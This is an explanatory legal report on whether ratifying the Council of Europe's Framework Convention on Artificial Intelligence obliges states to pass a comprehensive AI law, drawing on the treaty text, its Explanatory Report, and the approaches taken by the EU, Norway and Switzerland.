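# Does ratifying the Council of Europe AI Convention require a new comprehensive AI law?

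## What the Convention obliges a state to put into law

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty on the use of AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a European human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join agree to keep all activities involving an AI system, from its design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments disagree about what legislation this requires. Some believe their existing human-rights, data-protection and sector laws are enough. Others have passed or considered a comprehensive AI law, meaning one statute with binding rules for AI across many sectors, such as the EU's AI Act.

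### Origins, scope and status

Preparations for the Convention began in 2019. Stoyanova (2025) traces the drafting in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, using the versions that the negotiators made public. In December 2020, an expert committee published a feasibility study whose options included a framework convention, a treaty of broad principles that leaves states wide discretion over how to apply them. The committee thought this form would make states more willing to join, and would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that could obstruct innovation.

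A successor committee negotiated the text. The participants were the Council of Europe's member states, the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Explanatory Report, a commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), counts 68 representatives of civil society and industry among the observers. But the drafting group met in confidence, and the Council of Europe has not released the states' positions, so outsiders can see that a clause changed but usually can't tell why.

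The Convention applies to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It covers public authorities at every level and private contractors acting for them. Each state declares which approach it will take to other private companies. National defence is excluded entirely. A state need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Ordinary police work is covered. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is excluded unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

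Signing the Convention shows that a state intends to join, but the treaty's duties bind the state only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

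According to Overheid.nl, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the Convention but not ratified it, and France has not signed. On that record, no state yet has obligations under it, and governments are working out what it would require of them while they decide whether to ratify. Some web pages describe the Convention as already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that it would take effect on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others.

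### "Adopt or maintain"

Article 1(2) of the Convention, the general rule on implementation, requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the treaty. A state may therefore introduce new measures or keep existing ones, and legislation is only one of the kinds it can use. Most of the later articles repeat the phrase "adopt or maintain". Stoyanova quotes Article 4 as "adopt and maintain", but the word in the treaty is "or"; "and" would oblige every state to add something.

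The Explanatory Report explains the choice in paragraphs 16 to 21. States were meant to be able to rely on laws and mechanisms that predate the treaty, and the report says that either course "may be equally sufficient", but existing law is enough only if it meets the Convention's requirements. Under paragraphs 18 and 19, a state first assesses the risks that AI poses in a given context and then decides whether to apply existing measures or update its rules.

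Paragraph 20 lists a state's options. A state could leave its regulation unchanged, clarify it, enforce it better or make existing remedies easier to use. It could pass new legislation, set up compliance schemes or encourage industry agreements. It could also rely on guidance, circulars, internal procedures and case law, including measures with no binding force. Under the paragraph's final and most permissive sentence, appropriate administrative measures may satisfy any mention of "measures" in the Convention.

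The Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, according to its own opening lines. Stoyanova treats it as a supplementary aid under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, and possibly as part of the treaty's context. The Report's status hardly affects the central point, because the words "maintain" and "administrative or other" are in the treaty itself. The idea that non-binding guidance can be enough has weaker support because it rests mostly on the Report, and a state that relied on such guidance for every duty would be taking a risk.

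Article 1(2) permits "specific or horizontal measures", so a state may write rules for AI or use general law. The Convention uses "horizontal" for measures "that apply irrespective of the type of technology used", and the drafters give non-discrimination and data-protection law as examples. In the debate about AI regulation, the word usually means a single law for AI in all sectors, with the AI Act as the standard example. That is close to the opposite of technology-neutral law, and a reader who takes "horizontal" in this sense will wrongly read Article 1(2) as a call for comprehensive legislation.

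### Duties that mostly restate existing law

How far a state can rely on maintaining its existing measures depends on the duty. Article 4 obliges parties to keep AI activities consistent with the human-rights obligations they already have under international and domestic law. Article 10(1) does the same for equality and the ban on discrimination, and Article 11 for privacy and personal data. In the Explanatory Report, the drafters say they did not intend to create new human rights or human-rights obligations. They add that Article 11 does not require any particular regulatory measure, and that most of the negotiating states already had data-protection or privacy laws. Stoyanova finds Article 4 disappointing for this reason. The feasibility study had called for general rights to be made concrete so that people subject to AI systems would know what they could invoke, and Article 4 does not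 do this.

A state with a well-developed human-rights system still has work to do. According to paragraph 41 of the Explanatory Report, Article 4 requires parties to review their existing frameworks and ensure that these are "sufficient and effective" for AI. Article 10(2) adds a duty to take measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. The drafters had structural and historical disadvantage in mind, which a simple ban on unequal treatment may not address. But each state takes these measures in line with obligations it already has, so much of the duty is not new.

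Articles 5, 7 and 9, on democratic processes, human dignity and accountability, are broad enough that constitutional, electoral and liability law can meet much of what they require. Articles 12 and 13 are less demanding. Article 12 requires states to take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems, and Article 13 only calls on them to enable supervised testing environments, often known as regulatory sandboxes.

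### Duties a state may not yet meet

Other articles require things that general law may not already provide, because there was no earlier need for them. Article 8 requires each party to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and risk, including for identifying AI-generated content. Administrative and consumer law contain many general rules on openness, but older statutes are unlikely to require synthetic images to be marked as such. The drafters mention labelling and watermarking, provided that the techniques exist and work. For oversight, they accept almost any measure, from binding regulation to ethical guidelines and codes of practice.

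Article 14, on remedies, demands more. It applies in full to AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. A party must have measures to ensure that relevant information about such a system and its use is documented, provided to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, shared with the people affected. That information must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also have a real possibility of complaining to a competent authority.

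If an official rejects a person's welfare claim after looking at a risk score, a general duty to give reasons may reveal the official's grounds, but not necessarily what the scoring system measures or how far the official relied on it. Data-protection law may leave part of this gap open. Stoyanova points to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and to a similar right in Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection treaty. Both concern decisions based on automated processing alone, whereas Article 14 of the AI Convention also covers decisions in which a human used the machine's output. In paragraph 101 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters refer to "specific new obligations" in this context, which is slightly at odds with their assurance that the treaty adds no new human-rights obligations.

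The same paragraph leaves each state to judge which systems have a "significant" effect, and paragraph 102 lets it define "substantially informed", as long as the definition is consistent with human-rights law. Stoyanova objects that this creates two tiers of harm. In ordinary human-rights law, a person is entitled to a remedy for minor as well as grave interferences, and severity affects only how robust the procedure must be.

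Article 15 contains two duties of unequal strength. Where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, a party "shall ensure" effective procedural guarantees, and the drafters' example is human review before or after the decision. A party need only "seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with a machine, "as appropriate for the context". A chatbot on a government website would probably call for such a notice, while a covert police operation would not. Stoyanova regards this as a weakness, because people who do not know that an AI system was involved cannot challenge it.

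The most detailed duty is the one in Article 16, on risk management. A party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must:

- take account of the system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how probable the impacts are;
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake;
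- apply repeatedly throughout the system's life, with monitoring and documentation;
- require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes.

A single review at the time of purchase would fall short of this. According to paragraph 107 of the Explanatory Report, the state may sort systems into risk classes by regulation, or leave the assessment to whoever is responsible for the system, and it may confine that task to pre-defined categories. Article 16(4) adds that each party must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, though it does not have to ban anything.

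Finally, Article 26 requires one or more effective mechanisms to oversee compliance. A state may "establish or designate" these, so an existing data-protection authority, equality body or human-rights institution can take on the role. However, Article 26(2) sets strict conditions. The state "shall ensure", without qualifiers such as "seek to" or "as appropriate", that the overseers act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The drafters ask for functional independence, which a unit inside a government body can have if it is separate enough from the people it oversees. The condition on powers may be harder to meet, because a data-protection authority can usually investigate the handling of personal data, but the Convention also covers harm to democratic processes and AI systems that use no personal data.

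### Does this amount to a duty to legislate?

The strongest support for the view that ratification requires a new comprehensive AI law is paragraph 38 of the Explanatory Report, which describes a state's duty as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". On this reading, a list of statutes in force does not prove compliance. A welfare claimant must actually be able to contest an AI system's score, someone must reassess the system after an update, and the oversight body must be able to obtain the file. A ministry can order its own departments to do these things by circular, but in many countries it cannot bind independent agencies or self-governing municipalities that way, and the Convention covers them too. Giving a regulator the power to demand documents from a body that refuses to hand them over also usually requires a statute.

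Much of this is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. In the same paragraph, the drafters leave states free to choose the "ways and means" of reaching the result, and their comment is about Article 4 and human-rights obligations in general, not Articles 14, 16 or 26 in particular. Meeting an obligation of result also doesn't depend on the form of the law. If an amendment to a data-protection act gets the claimant the information, the state has met its obligation.

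Stoyanova doubts that the label fits. If the result is the prevention of harm, states cannot owe it, because harm happens constantly and human-rights law never treats harm alone as a breach. A court also asks what the state knew, whether it could have prevented the harm and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. If the result is only that regulation exists, the state does owe it, but it keeps discretion over what the regulation contains, so the label adds very little. Stoyanova infers that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duties should be.

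The drafting history is evidence against an implied duty to pass an AI statute. Stoyanova's comparison shows that the early drafts included several features that would have been difficult to provide without specific legislation, and that these were later removed.

| Subject | In the early drafts (2022 to early 2023) | In the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | Rights to see relevant records, to have a human review, and to know that one is dealing with AI | No freestanding rights; states must provide information, safeguards and, where appropriate, notice |
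| Levels of risk | "Significant" and "unacceptable" levels, the latter leading to bans | No levels; states assess whether a ban is needed |
| Use by public authorities | A legal basis, and a prior check of necessity and proportionality | No equivalent clause |
| Oversight | National supervisory authorities, with a procedure that could end in a ban | "Effective mechanisms" with independence, powers and resources |

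Because the negotiations were confidential, Stoyanova cannot show why negotiators removed any of these. Their removal still makes it hard to argue that the remaining general wording requires the same things. The clause on public authorities is a partial exception, because human rights law already requires a legal basis for any interference with a right. A government that uses AI to intrude on private life may therefore need a statute for that use whether or not it ratifies the Convention.

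Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract duties can be as robust as detailed ones, and compares them with the AI Act, which places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(3) of that Act, a system used in a sensitive field such as asylum can avoid high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Convention's general obligations have no such exception and apply to every AI system within its scope. This argument is persuasive for the Convention's Article 4 but less so for Articles 14 and 15, where the word "significantly" raises much the same problem of deciding which systems qualify.

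Ratifying the Convention can require a state to change its law, but not to pass a comprehensive AI law. Apart from a clause for federal states, the Convention permits no reservations, so a government cannot ratify it and opt out of Article 16 or Article 26. If its regulators lack the powers the Convention requires, or its citizens cannot get the information it requires, the state must close the gap, and its own constitution will often require a statute to do so. But Articles 4 to 16 and Article 26 do not require these rules to be in a single act, to apply only to AI or to copy the AI Act's risk classes.

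### Reports, and no court

The treaty has no court to rule on whether a state has misjudged its own law's compliance, but each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of the parties' own representatives. The first report is due within two years of joining, and others follow periodically. Each report describes what the state has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. The Conference will decide the report's format, and the treaty sets no timetable for the Conference's meetings.

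The Conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, although the drafters expect parties to consider them in good faith. When two parties disagree, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means, which may include the Conference. The treaty gives individuals no international complaint procedure.

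The European Court of Human Rights cannot find a state in breach of the AI Convention, but Stoyanova notes that it regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. A Council of Europe member state that reads Article 14 of the AI Convention narrowly could therefore face pressure in a case about private life or the right to a remedy. When Stoyanova wrote, the Court had not yet given a judgment on harm from an AI system.

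## How the treaty treats private companies, and why the EU and Norway use the AI Act

The Convention's duties on remedies and risk management apply automatically only to the public sector. For most private companies, each state chooses whether to apply them, and that choice strongly affects how much law the state needs.

### Which companies the full treaty covers

Under Article 3(1)(a), a state must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report extends this to private persons who exercise official powers and to companies that provide public services under contract. The full treaty therefore covers a software firm that scores welfare claims for a city, regardless of its government's position on regulating business.

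It is unclear exactly which companies belong to this group. Stoyanova compares the clause with the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a private body's conduct counts as the state's if the law gives that body governmental authority, or if it acts on the state's instructions or under its control. The two texts use different terms, and lawyers disagree about which services are public. One possible test is whether the state has historically performed the function. The full treaty might apply to a private clinic when it treats patients for the public health service, but not when it treats paying customers.

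Under Article 3(1)(b), each party "shall address risks and impacts" from all other companies' AI activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each party must also declare whether it will apply Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can amend this declaration at any time.

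Even when a state chooses direct application, the treaty's duties fall on the state, not on companies, and the state has to regulate companies through its own law. A customer whose bank rejects a loan application based on an AI score would therefore normally need a domestic statute to get an explanation.

### Why "opt-out" is only partly right

Critics often call the second option, other appropriate measures, an opt-out. In one respect it is, because a state that chooses it has no specific duty under Article 14 to make sure that people whose rights are significantly affected by a bank's AI system can get enough information to contest the result. The state does have that duty when a tax office uses such a system.

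A party must still adopt or maintain measures to address the risks. The Explanatory Report states in paragraph 29 that the obligation is binding on all parties and that addressing risks "is not merely acknowledging those risks". A party also may not use the clause to limit its other human-rights obligations.

The same paragraph then weakens the obligation considerably. It "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and parties may use administrative or even voluntary measures. A government could therefore point to an industry code of conduct. If companies ignored the code and people kept losing jobs or loans because of a discriminatory system, the government would struggle to argue that it had addressed the risk. The treaty does set a minimum, but it is vague because no court can rule under the treaty on whether a government has met it.

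In paragraph 30, the drafters expect states that choose the second option to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolves. They set no deadline and never require such a state to switch to direct application. A state could also amend its declaration to move from direct application to other measures.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, partly because the drafters' remark about legislation covers the whole of Article 3(1)(b), but the practical difference is probably bigger. A ministry can't bind a bank by issuing a circular, so a state that chooses direct application needs rules that bind companies. If its consumer, employment and data-protection laws don't already contain such rules, it will have to legislate, though not necessarily through a comprehensive AI law.

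### How the compromise arose

The first public drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. They also defined an AI "provider" and "user", which would have allowed the treaty to regulate companies directly. According to Stoyanova, the negotiators removed these definitions in the July 2023 draft. Stoyanova also reports that civil-society groups complained that the participation of non-European states such as the United States had diluted the treaty's safeguards, but it is unclear who wanted the definitions removed.

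By March 2024, the two options were in the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), the version that governments sent to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. The Assembly is made up of members of the Council of Europe states' national parliaments. Its legal affairs committee welcomed the draft but was firmer than the drafters about the need for legislation. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*, reported that the committee strongly believed legal regulation was necessary to avoid or mitigate AI's risks.

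In its opinion, summarised in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Assembly objected that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. It called on member states to recognise, when they ratified, that the treaty's principles and obligations apply fully to private actors. Digital Watch mentions no separate reply. The governments' representatives approved the draft on 30 April 2024, about two weeks after the opinion, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May. Article 3(1)(b) kept both options, with only minor wording changes.

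The Assembly's call to states did not depend on an amendment, however. Any state can answer it by choosing direct application.

### The declarations on record

Only three of the 21 signatories have made a private-sector declaration. The Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces all three in its record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

Norway chose direct application when it signed on 5 September 2024. Its one-sentence declaration commits it to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors, without naming any law. Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures". Its declaration closely follows the treaty's wording and identifies no measures. The drafters wanted declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency, but Ukraine's does not specify what Ukrainian companies will have to do.

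The EU made its declaration when it ratified the treaty in May 2026. It chose to apply the treaty directly to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and added that other EU law may contribute. The declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It is more informative than the other two declarations, but it ties the EU's commitment to the scope of one regulation.

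The remaining signatories, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and the United States, can wait until they ratify to declare how they will treat private companies. It is therefore not yet known what most signatories outside the EU will do.

### How the EU ratified

The AI Act was already law when the Convention opened for signature. The EU adopted it in June 2024, mainly to create uniform rules for its internal market. The EU did not need to write a new statute for the treaty because it is, in the Convention's terms, maintaining an existing measure. Its ratification is therefore weak evidence that the treaty requires a comprehensive AI law.

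In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission concluded that the AI Act should be the main law for implementing the Convention because the two overlap closely. Both use closely related definitions of an AI system, take a risk-based approach, exclude national security, and contain rules on transparency, risk assessment and complaints. The Commission also concluded that the EU alone could ratify the Convention. Under the EU treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and under the case law, this condition is met when EU law already covers the field "to a large extent".

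The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). National ministers approved ratification on 21 April by adopting the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Article 3 of the decision keeps the Commission's wording, under which the EU implements the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The acquis is the whole body of EU law, so this wording also allows the EU to implement the Convention through laws other than the AI Act.

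Under the decision, only the EU should become a party, so its member states do not ratify the Convention themselves. This is why none of them, including France, appears among the signatories. Because 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members are in the EU, the three ratifications by Council of Europe members that the Convention needs to enter into force must for now come from the other 19.

Member states keep some influence. Each may send a representative in the EU's delegation to the Conference of the Parties, where the EU will try to obtain 27 votes. If the EU doesn't get them, the Commission should propose letting member states join the Convention alongside the EU. Member states also remain responsible for national security, and their authorities enforce much of the AI Act.

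### How well the AI Act fits the Convention

For the EU to have the power to ratify the treaty, its rules need only overlap with the treaty "to a large extent", but to comply it must meet every duty the treaty sets. For several of those duties, the Commission relies on EU legislation other than the AI Act.

| Convention duty | Main EU law | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use and labelling of AI content (Articles 8 and 15(2)) | AI Act, Article 50 | Exceptions, including for some law-enforcement uses |
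| Risk management and testing (Article 16) | AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Postponed; few duties for other systems |
| Information that lets people contest decisions (Article 14) | AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86; GDPR | The AI Act rights cover only some high-risk systems |
| Complaints (Article 14) | AI Act, Article 85; GDPR | Each route depends on a breach of that law |
| Equality (Article 10) | Anti-discrimination directives | Technology-neutral |
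| Privacy (Article 11) | GDPR | Technology-neutral |
| Democratic processes (Article 5) | Digital Services Act; political-advertising regulation | Cover online services and political advertising |

Even the EU, which has the best-known comprehensive AI law, therefore relies on technology-neutral law for equality and privacy. The AI Act contributes more to transparency and risk management, where older laws are most likely to fall short.

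The AI Act covers Article 14 of the treaty least well. *Høringssvar* (Universitetet i Oslo, 2025), a submission by legal researchers to the Norwegian government, compares the two in detail. Article 26(11) of the Act entitles people to know that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation. Both rights cover systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure. Neither right covers systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI medical device would therefore usually have neither right under the Act, even though the device could significantly affect the patient's health.

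The researchers think this also weakens the right to complain. Article 85 lets people complain to an authority about breaches of the Act, but a patient with no right to an explanation has no breach to report when the hospital refuses one.

Their objection is strong but not conclusive. Each party has some room to decide which systems have significant effects and when to inform the people affected. Data-protection and patient-rights law may also give the patient some of what the AI Act does not provide. Still, the objection casts doubt on the claim in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Convention sets a global baseline and EU law a higher standard. The claim is true of the Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems, but not clearly true of Article 14.

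The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, the part that matters most here. According to the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay affects risk management, human oversight and the fundamental-rights impact assessments that public bodies must make before using certain systems. The right to an explanation also concerns high-risk systems, so in practice it is probably delayed too. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its transparency rules began to apply in August 2026.

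This does not yet put the EU in breach, because the Convention is not in force. If enough states ratify for it to take effect before December 2027, the EU will have to meet its duties under Articles 14 and 16 before its main law for doing so fully applies. It could argue that it has already "adopted" the measures, but a rejected job applicant cannot get an explanation under a rule that does not yet apply. In the meantime the EU would have to rely on the GDPR, anti-discrimination law and other existing rules, much like a state with no AI law.

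### Norway's AI bill

Norway is not in the EU but adopts much of its market law through the European Economic Area (EEA). In a December 2024 note reproduced in Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/1689*, the responsible ministry concluded that the AI Act is relevant to the EEA. Norway must adopt the Act as written, apart from adaptations in the EEA decision. Because this requires changes to Norwegian law, Norway's parliament, the Storting, must approve it.

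*Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), by the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, announced that a national act would take effect from late summer 2026, with the communications authority, Nkom, coordinating supervision. The ministry sent out a draft on 30 June 2025 and received close to 150 responses, but missed the 2026 target. BAHR reports that the ministry now hopes to put a bill before the Storting in spring 2027, and thinks the law is unlikely to take effect before the middle of that year. The ministry confirmed in a note updated on 12 November 2026, in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that the AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement and that it had not settled a date for the Norwegian law.

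The same consultation asked for views on ratifying the Convention. According to the Universitetet i Oslo submission, the ministry believes the changes it proposes for the AI Act will also be enough for the treaty. It thinks the public sector may not need new legislation even for Articles 14 and 15, because general administrative law and sector law already imply much of the required information and appeal rights. But it accepts that Norwegian law does not meet every duty in every situation. Its examples are the duties to give people an effective way to complain and to tell them when they are dealing with a machine, both of which the AI Act would cover.

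The researchers call this assessment inadequate. They argue that rights people must infer from general administrative law are unclear and unpredictable, and that the rights in the AI Act are too narrow for the reasons above. They want the ministry to examine sector legislation, which might need amendments and new rights. They are not asking for a larger AI act, however. On their account, Norway could pass a comprehensive AI law and still have to amend its health legislation.

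Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) is more satisfied. In *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), it supports ratification and the ministry's plan for a short act that incorporates the EU regulation, a method it thinks worked well for the GDPR. It also points out that its statute bars it from examining individual cases. It therefore could not hear people's complaints under Article 14.

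### What the EEA requires and what the Convention requires

The two sets of obligations differ most clearly on policing. The Convention covers ordinary policing, but the EEA Agreement does not cover police and justice cooperation, so some of the AI Act's limits on law enforcement would not bind Norway through that agreement. These include limits on predicting crime by profiling individuals and on live facial recognition in public places.

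The Universitetet i Oslo researchers report that the ministry does not think the Convention requires legislation as detailed as these provisions. The ministry also considers the practices already unlawful. Norway's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights require a clear statutory basis for intrusive surveillance, and no Norwegian police statute provides one for these uses. The researchers largely agree about the present law but recommend writing the bans into statute for clarity. NIM adds that the AI Convention may limit police use of AI even where the EEA rules do not apply. The ministry's position is sound as long as the Storting does not authorise such uses. If it did, the new statute would have to satisfy both conventions.

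EEA membership will require Norway to adopt the AI Act's rules for companies whether or not it ratifies the Convention. Ratification would also require Norway to ensure that companies meet the duties in Chapters II to VI of the Convention, but only because Norway chose to apply those duties to them directly. EEA membership did not require that choice, since Iceland and Liechtenstein, the other two non-EU states in the EEA, have signed without making a declaration.

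The Convention also does not require Norway to wait for the EEA negotiations. If the ministry's two examples are the only gaps, a short amendment creating a complaint route and a duty to notify people could close them sooner. The AI Act would overlap with that amendment within a few years, which is a practical reason to wait.

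## Checking existing law against the treaty: Switzerland

Switzerland is in neither the EU nor the EEA, so it doesn't have to adopt the AI Act, and it has no comprehensive AI law of its own. Before deciding whether to ratify the Convention, the Swiss government (the Federal Council) had officials compare the treaty with existing Swiss law, article by article. Their published findings show in some detail how much of the treaty existing law can satisfy.

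### The studies and the decision

In 2019, a federal working group concluded that Swiss law was in principle sufficient for AI. The Federal Council reopened the question in November 2023, after AI had spread and negotiators had begun work on the Convention. *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), brings together the three studies that followed: a comparison of other countries, a survey of federal agencies and a legal analysis.

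*Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024), by OFCOM (BAKOM in German), covered 20 countries and found no approach that clearly prevailed, so it gave the government little guidance. Some countries, such as Israel, preferred sector-specific rules, while others, such as Brazil and South Korea, were working on cross-sector laws. Few countries outside the EU had binding rules specific to AI.

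Officials surveyed 66 federal agencies about AI rules in their fields, and 41 replied. Most respondents thought that sector rules alone were not enough, and 80% saw a place for a cross-sector approach. They pointed out that problems such as transparency arise in every field, and that separate offices would tackle them at different speeds and perhaps in contradictory ways. More than a third of the agencies did not answer, so the evidence is modest, but it carries some weight because these agencies would write the sector rules.

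OFCOM then set out three options:

- Continue with sector rules and do not ratify. Each office would go on amending its own legislation as the need arose.
- Ratify the Convention and make the changes it requires, either minimally or more fully. In the fuller version, companies would have duties about as extensive as those of public bodies.
- Ratify it and also adopt product rules modelled on the AI Act, with risk classes and duties for those who provide or use AI systems.

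OFCOM thought the last option would probably require a separate law. If Switzerland only ratified the Convention, it would need some cross-sector measures, but OFCOM left open whether to put these in existing laws or a new one, calling that a technical question for later.

The main argument for following the AI Act was about trade and has no bearing on what the Convention requires. Under an agreement with the EU, Swiss bodies can certify many products for the EU market. The agreement covers 20 product sectors and about two thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial products. The AI Act affects 12 of those sectors. Once the Act's product rules apply, a Swiss machine with an AI component may need a second assessment by a body in the EU. Copying the Act would remove the need for that assessment only if the EU also extended the agreement, which OFCOM thought impossible before 2028.

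On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided to ratify the Convention and amend Swiss law where necessary. Amendments should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures would supplement the amendments. Work on rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport would also continue, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025). Switzerland signed the Convention in March 2025.

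### How the officials compared the two

The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) produced the legal analysis, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). For each article, the office set out what the treaty requires, described the Swiss rules that already apply, and judged whether they offer enough protection. Swiss law could meet the duty, fall short of it, or have no corresponding rules.

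When the office found a gap, it also had to consider what kind of measure could close it. The Convention allows circulars and guidance, but Article 164 of the Swiss constitution requires a federal statute for all important rules, including those that restrict constitutional rights, set out people's rights and duties, or give federal bodies new tasks. Much of the need for legislation in Switzerland therefore comes from its own constitution.

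A circular would probably not be enough for companies either, because duties on a company can restrict its economic freedom, which is a constitutional right. The Bundesamt für Justiz also doubts that voluntary measures could meet the treaty's aims without any state involvement, although the state could require or support self-regulation. This position is stricter than the Explanatory Report, which allows voluntary measures for the private sector.

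The office therefore assumed that Switzerland would also apply the Convention's provisions to companies, but only where fundamental rights already have some effect between private parties. For example, the constitutional right to equal pay for women and men binds employers directly. Most other rights apply to companies only through ordinary statutes. The office's position remains a working assumption until Switzerland makes its private-sector declaration.

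The office had little time for the analysis, considered the law only up to August 2024 and expected many points to need further study. It also left out the law of the cantons, Switzerland's 26 member states, which would have to implement the treaty in their own fields. The office concluded that people generally could not rely on the Convention directly in a Swiss court. If a court found that parliament had failed to act, it would probably just call on parliament to do so, and a person affected by a gap in the law would have to wait for new legislation.

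### Where Swiss law meets the treaty and where it falls short

The office later condensed its findings into nine factsheets for a workshop with interested groups (Bundesamt für Justiz, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, 2025). The factsheets also include possible remedies but don't commit the government to any of them.

Of the Convention's requirements, Swiss law best meets those on democratic processes. The constitution protects voters' freedom to form and express their will, and courts can annul a vote if that freedom was not secure. Criminal and data-protection law cover some forms of manipulation. Switzerland bans political advertising on radio and television but does not regulate it online. OFCOM nevertheless sees no immediate need to change the law, either on democratic processes or to meet the Convention's duty to consult the public on important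 AI questions.

Swiss law is weaker on transparency. Federal bodies must usually publish the source code of software they develop or commission, but the code of a machine-learning system reveals little about how it reaches a result. The federal administration keeps a list of its AI projects, but departments report to it voluntarily. Swiss law has no general duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, to label AI-generated content or to register AI systems. The Convention does not require a register, but OFCOM suggests a public register of state systems as part of a minimum implementation. A fuller implementation might extend the register to companies.

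Swiss data protection law has a gap where people make decisions with the help of AI. Article 21 of the federal Data Protection Act requires companies and federal bodies to tell a person about a fully automated decision and let them state their view. Under Article 25, the person can also ask about the logic behind it. Neither right applies when an employee uses an AI score to decide, or when the decision is about a company. The Convention's article on remedies covers decisions that AI "substantially informed". The Bundesamt für Justiz believes that parliament probably needs to act, while OFCOM wrote that the Data Protection Act currently appears sufficient. Both can be right, because a law can protect personal data adequately without giving people everything they need to contest a decision.

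The Swiss constitution forbids public bodies to discriminate, but there is no general ban on discrimination between private parties. For companies, gender-equality law covers employment, disability law covers some services, and the Civil Code's protection of personality can help in individual cases. The office reads the Convention as requiring protection against discrimination to be as effective when AI is involved as when it is not. That is difficult if nobody can tell which criteria a model used, so the factsheets propose more transparency and a check for discrimination as part of risk assessment.

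Risk assessment is one of two areas in which OFCOM says new legal bases are necessary. The Data Protection Act already requires an impact assessment when data processing poses a high risk. But this duty does not apply to AI systems that use no personal data, and it does not necessarily cover rights such as protection from discrimination. The Act also sets no immediate penalty for skipping an assessment, although the federal data-protection commissioner can order the assessment and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs. The remedy under discussion would add a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, coordinated with the existing one to avoid duplicate work. A minimum version could apply to public bodies and a small group of companies.

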